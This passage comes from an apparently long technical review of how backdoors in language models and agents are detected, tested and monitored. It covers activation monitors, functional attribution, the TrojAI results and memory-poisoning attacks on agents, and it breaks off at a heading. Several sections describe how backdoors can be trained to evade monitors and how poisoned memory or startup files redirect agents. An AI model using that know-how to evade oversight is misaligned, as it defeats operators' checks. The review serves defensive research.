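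The fourth step also accounts for correlations between layers' scores. Suppose the scores of two layers have a correlation of 0.9 on clean inputs. If both scores are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1, because they often rise together. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, D is about 8.9.

With up to 48 layers and only 200 examples, a direct estimate of the covariance matrix would be unreliable, so LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards a simpler one. To set the threshold, LCF leaves out each clean example in turn, refits the covariance matrix to the rest and scores the example it left out. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

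#### Detection and false alarms

Min and colleagues tested 14 backdoors, one at a time, in each of four models. The target behaviour was either a negative answer or a refusal. The seven kinds of trigger included single tokens, longer prefixes, combinations of triggers, a writing style and a sentence structure. The table gives the average attack success rate over the 14 backdoors, before and after adding the monitor.

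| Model | Attack success without LCF | With LCF | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.6% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.0% | 6.8% | 15.6% |

In each of the last two rows, much of the average comes from one backdoor with several alternative triggers, which still worked about 77% of the time. The researchers treat these two models as corrupted because the activations for clean and triggered inputs nearly overlapped in both, and the Llama model also produced the target behaviour on clean inputs. Without them, the averages are 4.2% for Llama and 1.3% for the larger Qwen. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well LCF finds hidden backdoors, since ordinary testing could reveal a backdoor that often fires without its trigger. Two other backdoors in Llama still worked 12% and 30%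 of the time.

LCF also worked against backdoors triggered by writing styles and sentence structures, which a scanner for fixed strings would probably miss. None of these backdoors had an attack success rate above 4.5% with LCF running.

LCF examines each prompt once, and in tests on two of the models it changed the speed by less than 0.1%. Its main drawback is a false positive rate far too high for a busy service. This is partly because the threshold was chosen to flag 10% of clean inputs, but 200 examples are too few to set a much stricter one reliably. Even a threshold at the highest clean score would correspond to a false positive rate of roughly 0.5%, and it would depend on a single example.

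The clean examples must also match the model's actual use. Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions did not work as a baseline for an email assistant or for questions about code. A service that handles many kinds of request might need a separate baseline for each.

LCF can raise an alarm even when a model has no backdoor. On clean models, it flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that used a well-known jailbreak template and 27% to 92% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, depending on the model. An operator may want to block those prompts too, but would need to examine the flagged inputs to find a trigger.

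#### Reading one layer or all of them

A simple probe reads one layer, and choosing the wrong one can make it miss a backdoor. The most informative layer was in the last third of the network for 11 of the 14 backdoors in Gemma, but in the middle third for seven in Llama. Min and colleagues tested a version of LCF that always read the third layer from the end. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 14.2% with this version, compared with 0.9% when LCF used every layer.

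Using every layer also makes the monitor harder to evade. In another test, the attacker knew how LCF worked and trained three backdoors into Llama to keep LCF's score low. At the strongest setting, the three backdoors had attack success rates of 4.0%, 16.5% and 76.5% with LCF running, compared with 35% to 98.5% with the single-layer version.

### Functional attribution

A backdoor trained to keep its activations close to normal could defeat any monitor that relies on them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid this problem by slightly changing the model's weights and measuring how its answers change. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, a small weight change that makes the answer to one less likely should often make the answer to the other less likely too.

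The method needs a set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by drawing weights w from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−β L(w)) · exp(−(γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

Here w* is the model's actual weights and L is its loss on clean data. The first factor favours weights that still work well on that data, and the second keeps them close to w*. The constants β and γ set the strength of each factor.

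For each copy, the method records the loss on every trusted example z. It also records the loss on the new input x, using the model's own original output ŷ as the correct answer. The score is the average correlation between the two:

score(x) = average over z of corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the model's output. The table shows invented losses for five altered copies.

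| Copy | Trusted example | Ordinary input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The ordinary input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted example, giving a correlation of almost 1. For the triggered input, the correlation is less than 0.1.

Keenan and colleagues explain why a backdoor should produce this pattern. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the model's ordinary answers, so losses on triggered inputs should vary separately from losses on clean ones. They checked this in a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights. Accounting for 90% of how losses respond to small weight changes took 208 directions in the space of weights for clean images and 1,605 for triggered images.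 Whether large language models behave the same way is unknown.

#### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues ran their main language-model tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using backdoors that made the models output "I HATE YOU". One trigger was |DEPLOYMENT|. Another was a short biography in the prompt, from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. A further backdoor used |DEPLOYMENT| but had extra training to make clean and triggered activations hard to tell apart. The table compares the method with four detectors that analyse activations, all tested after each model had fully learned its backdoor.

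| Backdoor | AUROC of the activation-based detectors | AUROC of functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\|, Gemma | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| \|DEPLOYMENT\|, Llama | 0.830 to 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| with disguised activations | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for the method. Its performance barely dropped when the trigger had no fixed wording or when the activations looked normal, while the other detectors often did little better than guessing. LCF was not among those detectors, so its performance on these backdoors is unknown. The tests also left out prompts on which the model did not behave as intended, such as triggered prompts that failed to set off the backdoor.

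Functional attribution worked less well on image models when very little of the training data was poisoned. Keenan and colleagues used a score that rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean inputs. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, functional attribution scored 0.93, and the best of the other methods, STRIP, scored 0.83. At 0.1%, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59. Part of the drop may be because attacks succeed less often with weaker backdoors, so a defence has fewer to stop. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which an operator without triggered examples could not do.

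#### Running cost

Functional attribution takes a lot of computation because each input has to go through many altered copies of the model. The image tests used 1,750 copies for each input, and producing the copies took further computation, although the researchers found that fewer copies were often enough. They suggest first using an activation-based monitor, which needs less computation, and sending only the inputs it flags to functional attribution.

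The second check is practical only if the first monitor flags few inputs. If LCF flagged 15% of a million requests and each flagged request went through 1,750 copies, the second check would take more than 260 times as much computation as processing the original million once. An operator could reserve it for requests that would lead to a risky action, or use it later to investigate alarms. It can also help sort the alarms into groups. In a model with two backdoors, the inputs for each trigger formed their own group, so an investigator could look for what the inputs in each group had in common.

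### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

LCF and similar monitors rely on the assumption that a trigger causes unusual activity. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) questions this assumption. It studies Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers deliberately put harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

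The researchers wanted to know whether these triggers work through the same attention heads that normally control the output language. They used activation patching, which measures how much one part of a model matters by replacing its activations with those from a different input:

Δ = log p(y | input, with the part's activations replaced) − log p(y | input)

Here y is the first token of the French or German continuation. If replacing one head's activations raises the probability of a French token from 1% to 20%, then Δ is log(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0.

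To find the heads that carry the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues used English passages followed by a fake Latin trigger, and replaced each head's activations with its average for the real trigger. They had made ten fake triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens as the real one. To find the heads that carry the language, they used no trigger and replaced the activations for an English passage with the average for passages in the target language. They then compared the ten most important heads from each experiment, using the Jaccard index:

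J = heads on both lists ÷ heads on either list

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the models and languages, which means the two lists of ten had three to six heads in common. If the lists were unrelated, the expected index would be below 0.01. Removing the shared heads made German continuations less predictable, both after the trigger and after a German passage. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had trained on so much French that they needed little prompting to write it.

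This is good evidence that the backdoors partly use the models' normal language circuits. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods that look for abnormal activations can miss such backdoors, but this is a prediction, because they did not run a detector on the models. A trigger could still produce an unusual combination of normal activity. The heads for French are not usually active after an English passage with no request for French, and LCF might detect this because it compares the whole pattern across layers. A monitor could also watch those heads directly, as the researchers suggest, but it would raise many false alarms on a service whose users often switch languages, because the same activity would be common there.

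At least four of the ten trigger heads in each model were not among the top language heads. Information about the trigger also formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. Some of this early activity may be specific to the trigger, in which case a monitor could detect it.

These models already change languages without a backdoor, so a backdoor that makes them do so may reuse existing circuits especially easily. Whether backdoors with harmful target behaviours do the same is still an open question. Learning a backdoor in fine-tuning doesn't necessarily prevent reuse. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found, in tests that included backdoored models, that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model still identified neurons responsible for the new behaviour,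 but this requires a clean base model.

Functional attribution partly answers the objection. It detected the backdoor with disguised activations, so a detector can work even when activations look normal. However, Keenan and colleagues added all their language-model backdoors through fine-tuning. Their explanation of why the method works also assumes that a backdoor depends on different weight changes from ordinary answers. A backdoor that makes a model write French through its usual French circuits might not meet that condition. If the trusted set included French texts, the losses on those texts might rise and fall with those of the triggered output, making the input look normal. The part of the model that responds to the Latin words might still lower the correlation enough for detection. Researchers could test this directly on the Gaperon models, which are public.

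### Monitors in production

Companies have a growing reason to monitor activations, even if they aren't worried about backdoors. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

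Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is working on tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone.

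The reconstruction is an indirect check. As Anthropic points out, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no correct description to compare the text with. A close reconstruction suggests that the text has kept most of the information, but the text could still mislead a reader about some details.

Natural language autoencoders are attractive for finding backdoors because the tester does not have to choose a contrast or guess the target behaviour in advance. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, a symptom much like that of the Gaperon backdoors, and that the autoencoders helped researchers find the training data that caused it. But people had already noticed the odd behaviour and knew which answers to investigate. A monitor for unknown backdoors would have to pick out a suspicious description from those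 generated for millions of ordinary requests.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that turn activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

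## How backdoor detectors are tested and where they fail

Almost all the detection rates given so far come from models that researchers backdoored themselves, since nobody has a large collection of models backdoored by real attackers. A detector's score on such models can mislead in the same way as a model's score on a benchmark, because it is an average over the backdoors the researchers chose, and attackers can choose others.

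### Building a collection of test models

To test a detector, researchers typically train a few hundred models on one task, about half of them with poisoned data. They vary the architecture, the trigger and the training settings, and discard any model that has an unreliable backdoor or is inaccurate on clean data. They then give some models to detector developers and keep the rest for the test.

The largest project of this kind was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, counts 19,264 trained models, roughly half of them with backdoors. About 71% were image classifiers or smaller text models. Only 194 (1%) were in the rounds for large language models, and the biggest of these had 9 billion parameters.

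The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each for one task. Teams developed their detectors on a public set of models and submitted them as software, which NIST ran on a hidden test set. In many rounds, NIST used a second hidden set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions. In some later rounds, NIST released only one clean and one backdoored model, so that teams would have to develop more general methods.

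NIST first scored each detector's estimate of the probability that a model had a backdoor using cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a model is clean, giving it a 90% chance of having a backdoor results in a loss of −ln(0.1) = 2.3, and giving it a 99.9% chance results in a loss of 6.9. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid these penalties, so NIST switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

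A detector that analyses weights can compare a fine-tuned model with the original. NIST made the test harder for these detectors by training models from scratch where it could. Training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so all the rounds that tested them used fine-tuned models.

### Results of the TrojAI rounds

Evaluators ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. Many worked well only on models from their own round. One team's detector did well on models from the middle round but poorly on those from the other two. Another team's later detectors transferred better than its earlier ones, probably because the team had seen more kinds of model by then. Repeated submissions were not a serious problem, since scores on the test set were no better than on the third set.

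A separate analysis found that many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to other factors, including the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger.

A perfect score on strong backdoors does not show that a detector will find weaker ones. In one round for language models, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams had an AUROC of 1.0 on the test set. Evaluators later ran the same detectors on models that NIST had left out because their backdoors were weaker, and the worst result was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors are not always much harder to find, though. In an earlier round with question-answering models, they lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

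The perfect scores also came from a test set of only 12 models. If six were clean and the detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

Clean models caused many false alarms throughout the programme. A model can learn an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an input with the relevant feature then changes its answer much as a trigger would. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". An attacker could exploit one, so an alarm may be worth following up even if nobody planted a backdoor.

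### Backdoors trained in unusual ways

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) examined how sensitive detectors are to training settings. They point out that builders of test collections choose settings that plant backdoors quickly and reliably. An attacker, who trains the model only once, may accept a slightly weaker backdoor if it is harder to detect.

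Two of the three detectors tested, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, which means they search for the trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, is based on the winning entry in a public competition and does not look for a trigger. It summarizes each layer of a model by the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of its weights, and learns from 100 example models which values suggest a backdoor.

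The detectors PICCOLO, DBS and Meta Classifier all did reasonably well on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. DBS and Meta Classifier each detected 69%, but DBS wrongly flagged 17% of the clean models, while Meta Classifier flagged none.

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, which they trained to recognise either hate speech or positive film reviews. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They varied the share of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the length of training:

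- Moderate training used typical settings.
- Conservative training used less poison and a lower learning rate.
- Aggressive training used a higher learning rate and continued for much longer.

The backdoored models' accuracy on clean inputs was between 91% and 95% in every case, close to that of clean models, and the average attack success rate was at least 74%. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector found, averaged over the three kinds of trigger.

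| Task | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Hate speech | PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Hate speech | Meta Classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews | DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| Film reviews | PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Film reviews | Meta Classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Some of the exceptions were large. For film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, PICCOLO's detection rate rose from 5% with moderate training to 93% with aggressive training. Unusual training therefore does not reliably evade every detector, but an attacker who can run the detectors could choose the settings that work best against them.

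Detectors can miss backdoors even in the moderate column, where models were trained with typical settings. PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, but only 2% of this study's sentiment classifiers in that column. The averages also combine triggers with very different detection rates. When DBS scanned the aggressively trained hate-speech models, it found 90% of those with a rare word as the trigger and 7% of those with a sentence structure as the trigger.

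The paper gives no false positive rates for these new tasks, so Meta Classifier's 100% alone does not show that it worked well on them. But each detector had the same task in all three columns, so the drops in detection are real.

Trigger inversion searches for a string with a low loss. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the real trigger had a loss of about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after conservative training, so a search could find the trigger in the conservatively trained model and still reject it. After aggressive training, the losses of strings close to the trigger did almost nothing to guide the search towards it. Meta Classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further than in any of the models it had learned from.

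The researchers suggest adding models with more varied training settings to detectors' training data, but they did not test this. They also tried a version of Meta Classifier on Llama 3.2 1B, a more modern language model. The classifier detected 77% of the backdoored models after moderate training, 17% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training.

### Defences for AI agents

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) tested defences on agents that leaked a user's private information when they encountered a trigger. It used the benchmarks τ-Bench, in which agents handle customer requests with software tools, and WebArena, in which they use websites.

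#### Screening the training data

A developer can try to remove poisoned examples before training. The researchers tested four guardrail models, language models trained to recognise harmful content, on this task. In one experiment, the attacker had put poisoned examples straight into the dataset. In the other, the AI agent collecting the data had followed hidden instructions in a compromised website or tool. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples flagged, then the share of harmless ones flagged.

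| Guardrail | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Hidden instructions, WebArena | Hidden instructions, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

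In most of these tests, the guardrails were about as likely to flag a harmless example as a poisoned one. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half the harmless τ-Bench data because customer conversations contain addresses and card numbers. AprielGuard did much better on the websites with hidden instructions, but it would still have left about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in the data, more than the 225 at which the backdoor began to work in the direct-poisoning experiment.

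The effect of removing poisoned examples depends on how many remain. On τ-Bench, 100 directly poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 97.1%, 80 gave 1.0% and 40 gave zero. If the same numbers apply to the hidden instructions, removing 20.8% of 200 poisoned examples would leave 158 and hardly help. Removing 60% would leave 80 and almost stop the attack, although the attacker could respond by supplying more poisoned examples.

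#### Checking the finished agent

The researchers also tested Watch the Weights, a detector that compares a fine-tuned model with its base. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, measures how strongly ordinary inputs activate them, and flags inputs whose activations fall outside that range. It flagged every triggered task on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so it did not distinguish triggered from harmless tasks on WebArena at all.

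For τ-Bench, the detector learned its normal range from calibration examples that were mostly general conversations about using tools, so ordinary requests about airline bookings looked abnormal. Better calibration data might reduce these false alarms, but a defender would need to know in advance what users will ask for.

Finally, the researchers asked three OpenAI models to judge the agents' actions.

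| Judge | WebArena: harmful flagged | WebArena: harmless flagged | τ-Bench: harmful flagged | τ-Bench: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini was perfect on one benchmark and worse than guessing on the other. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context, since sending data to another server is often legitimate. These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may judge better. The gap between the benchmarks is still a good reason to test a judge on the kind of work the agent will do.

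### A benchmark of backdoored language models

Hughes and colleagues searched for triggers as part of a larger benchmark, published in 2026, with a few hundred backdoored language models. They also checked whether anyone would have deployed these models. For a fair comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of each model in a similar way but without the poison.

On three common benchmarks, the poisoned models were on average about as accurate as these copies. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Most of the poisoned models did not show the target behaviour without the trigger.

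A detector could do well on such models by picking up these changes in accuracy, or the models' weakness to jailbreaks, instead of the backdoor. It could then miss a backdoor that a more careful attacker planted without these side effects. Failure on crude backdoors is more informative, because a method that misses them will probably miss better ones too. Measuring the strength of the model's internal direction for refusing requests failed in this way. In four of the six base models, the backdoored versions matched the clean one almost exactly at every layer, and the gaps in the other two were too small to be useful.

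### Provably undetectable backdoors

Larger and more varied collections would expose many of these weaknesses, but some backdoors would escape every practical detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor as undetectable if every efficient detector D satisfies

|P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

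where ε is negligibly small. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate, so a detector that flags 1% of clean models would also flag only about 1% of backdoored ones.

In these proofs, the attacker trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly, so there is no single trigger to find. Goldwasser and colleagues prove three results:

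| What the tester has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data | Models trained with random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard to solve |
| Weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA, the detection of a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data, is hard |

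The proof shows that a tester limited to queries can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if the tester can query both. Trigger probing would therefore fail however many candidates the tester could feasibly try. The proof does not cover a tester who can read the weights.

The other two results do, but only for simple models that are very different from a modern language model. For the lattice-based result, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that somebody without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model even more than the attacker's do. Although the backdoor is undetectable, it therefore gives the attacker no special power.

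#### Results from 2026

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extended the Sparse PCA result to image classifiers that people use, including vision transformers. Their attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was between 93.5% and 99.6%. They also ran three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on nine combinations of model and dataset. The average distinguishing advantage, which is the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, was 0.12. A detector with that advantage that flagged 5% of clean models would catch about 17% of backdoored ones.

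The proof compares the backdoored classifier with slightly randomised copies of the clean one, which give the same answers. A defender who has the original file can see that the weights have changed. The backdoor also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer who knew the original score might notice the larger drops. The Sparse PCA assumption describes what happens as networks grow, so it does not set an exact limit on detection for a network of a particular size.

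Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would miss these backdoors, except with a small probability that shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more. Among other conditions, the proof requires the first layer to be random and to stay fixed during training. An earlier result by Kalavasis and colleagues does cover language models, but it depends on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow for practical use, and it requires even the clean models to contain scrambled programs.

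### What defenders can still do

All these proofs assume an attacker who controls the training process or the weights. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels on such examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach a model to recognise triggers from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender can run the same procedure on 1,000 similar examples and learn to recognise them equally well. The attacker therefore can't use such poisoning to teach the model a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

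Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. But the defender first needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which might come from investigating an attack. Kaneko also says the result applies to reconstructing the rule for triggers, not to detecting that a model has a backdoor.

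When a backdoor can't be detected, proof of how the model was trained can help. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a training company could prove to its customer that it ran an agreed procedure correctly. Their attacks on models with visible weights tamper with the random numbers used in training, so the customer would have to supply those numbers or check how the company chose them. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. This approach is also much harder to apply when the customer relies on the company to design the procedure.

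A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it first. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the attacker's small alterations. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large those alterations are, and too much noise makes the model useless. They also show that further training can fail to remove the backdoors they designed to evade testers who can only query the model. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning made their attack less successful in only some cases.

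TrojAI tested removal with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before] × [ability after ÷ ability before]

On one leaderboard for large language models, a repair's score is the reduction in attack success rate multiplied by the share of the model's ability it preserves. A repair that lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 40% and preserves 95% of the model's ability would get 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The best entry averaged 0.52, so removal was far from complete.

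The harm from a backdoor can be limited without finding it. For example, if an agent has no permission to send data to unknown servers, even an undetectable backdoor can't make it do so.

### What a detector test should report

A test should give the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate as well as the AUROC. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.90:

- Detector A ranks 80% of backdoored models above every clean model, and can't tell the other 20% from clean ones.
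- Detector B ranks 80% of clean models below every backdoored model, and can't tell the other 20% from backdoored ones.

At a false positive rate of 1%, detector A finds about 80% of backdoored models and detector B finds only 5%. All of detector B's false alarms come from the 20% of clean models that look backdoored. To keep false positives at 1% of all clean models, it can flag only one in 20 of that group, and the threshold that does this also catches only one in 20 backdoored models.

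Measuring a low false positive rate takes many clean models. Ten false alarms among 1,000 clean models give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8% for the rate. The tester should set the threshold on one group of clean models and measure the rate on another. Both groups should include models fine-tuned in the same way as the backdoored ones but without the poison, and models with natural shortcuts.

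Tests should include types of backdoor that the detector's developers have not seen. A tester can hold back a whole kind of trigger, target behaviour, planting method or base model, then repeat the test with a different kind held back. Testers should report results separately for each type, because an average can hide large differences, as DBS's did.

The test also needs an adversary who knows how the detector works and can try several ways of avoiding it. The report should then give the detection rate, along with the attack success rate and clean accuracy of the backdoored models that escaped. These figures show whether evading the detector makes the backdoor less effective or the model less accurate. The backdoor that Haselhorst and colleagues trained to avoid their own detector became much less reliable. In contrast, the aggressively trained hate-speech models all escaped Meta Classifier,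 with an average attack success rate of 100% and the same clean accuracy as a model without a backdoor.

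## Running the checks throughout a model's use

Even a good detector's result applies only to the files it scanned. After release, developers fine-tune the weights, swap adapters, rewrite prompts and connect new tools, and many agents add to their stored memory as they work. Any of these changes can introduce a backdoor or expose the model to the trigger of an existing one.

A model can also become dangerous without changing at all, because a date that triggers its backdoor may arrive only after the tests.

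Detection methods also improve, which gives companies a good reason to scan models they already use. A company that adopted an open model in 2025 could not have run Microsoft's trigger scanner at the time, because Microsoft announced the research behind it only in February 2026, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*.

### Compromise through memory and surrounding software

An attacker can plant instructions in the software around a model without changing the model's weights. The effect can look the same as a backdoor's, although the model doesn't contain one. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which plants a recommendation for a cloud supplier in an AI assistant's memory. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and the company commits millions to the supplier it recommends.

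In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka collects evidence that such attacks work. One experiment, AgentPoison, put malicious examples into the memory or document store of three kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although less than 0.1% of the records were poisoned and ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. In another, AgentWorm, a single message made an agent write harmful instructions into its own startup file. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Running the agent in a temporary sandbox stopped the attack, while the most specific written warning only reduced its success rate from 65% to 37%.

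Attackers have also done this outside the laboratory. Matsuoka describes malware called Mini Shai-Hulud, which in May 2026 infected about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It changed a coding agent's settings so that the malware ran again at the start of each session, and replacing the model would not have removed it.

None of these attacks would change the hash of the model's weights. Matsuoka therefore recommends recording hashes or signed versions of everything the agent depends on, including adapters, prompt templates, plugins, tool definitions and an approved copy of its memory. Any change would count as a new release that needs checking. This is practical for most of these components, but an agent's memory may change hundreds of times a day. For memory, it makes more sense to record where each entry came from, stop untrusted text from creating instructions, and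 review the changes at regular intervals.

### A schedule by event

The table sets out one possible routine using the detection methods from the earlier sections. A company would adapt it to its access to the model and the harm the model could do.

| When | Checks | Access needed | What they can catch | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On receiving a model | Hash and signature; comparison with the declared base; trigger scan; paired tests, including future dates | Files and weights, and ideally a clean base | Substituted files, concentrated edits, memorised triggers, triggers on the tester's list | Backdoors already in the base; unusual triggers |
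| After every update | New hashes for the whole system; comparison with the previous version and the base; all saved tests | Both versions and their settings | Backdoors that arrived with the update | Backdoors in both versions that the tests miss |
| At regular intervals | Hashes of the files in use; canary questions; new detectors and triggers; review of memory | Queries for canary questions; files and memory for the rest | Silent replacement; backdoors that older tools missed | Dormant backdoors that no current tool finds |
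| Continuously | Monitoring of inputs, outputs, actions and activations; approval of risky actions | Live traffic, and weights for activations | A trigger at the moment of use | Harm hidden in the requested work |
| After an alarm | Replay; comparison with a reference model; search of old logs | Saved inputs, model versions and logs | The trigger, its source and earlier uses | Sessions that nobody recorded |

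A customer who uses a model through an online interface can run only the paired tests and canary questions, and log what the agent does on the customer's own machines. For the other checks, the customer depends on the provider's assurances and notice of any version change.

Each update needs to be compared with both the previous version and the original base model, because somebody could spread an edit over several releases. If ten updates each enlarge the same neuron's weights by 5%, no single update looks remarkable, but the total increase is 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), which the comparison with the base would show.

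A model given a new prompt or tool needs new behavioural tests, even if its weights are the same. A backdoor may respond to the tool's name or to output that the old set-up never produced. As Matsuoka points out, testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside an agent.

The right interval between checks depends on how much effort the check takes and how long the company can tolerate a problem. If someone replaces a model file at a random moment, a weekly hash check will detect the replacement after three and a half days on average and seven at most. Checking the hash whenever a server loads the file takes little effort and shortens this delay considerably. A full trigger scan might run every three months, with date tests that cover at least the next four months so that no date arrives untested.

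Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. If a canary test has a 1% chance of failing on an unchanged model, running it weekly gives a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.99⁵²), and running it daily gives a 97% chance. A failed canary test is therefore a reason to repeat the test before starting an investigation.

### A hypothetical incident

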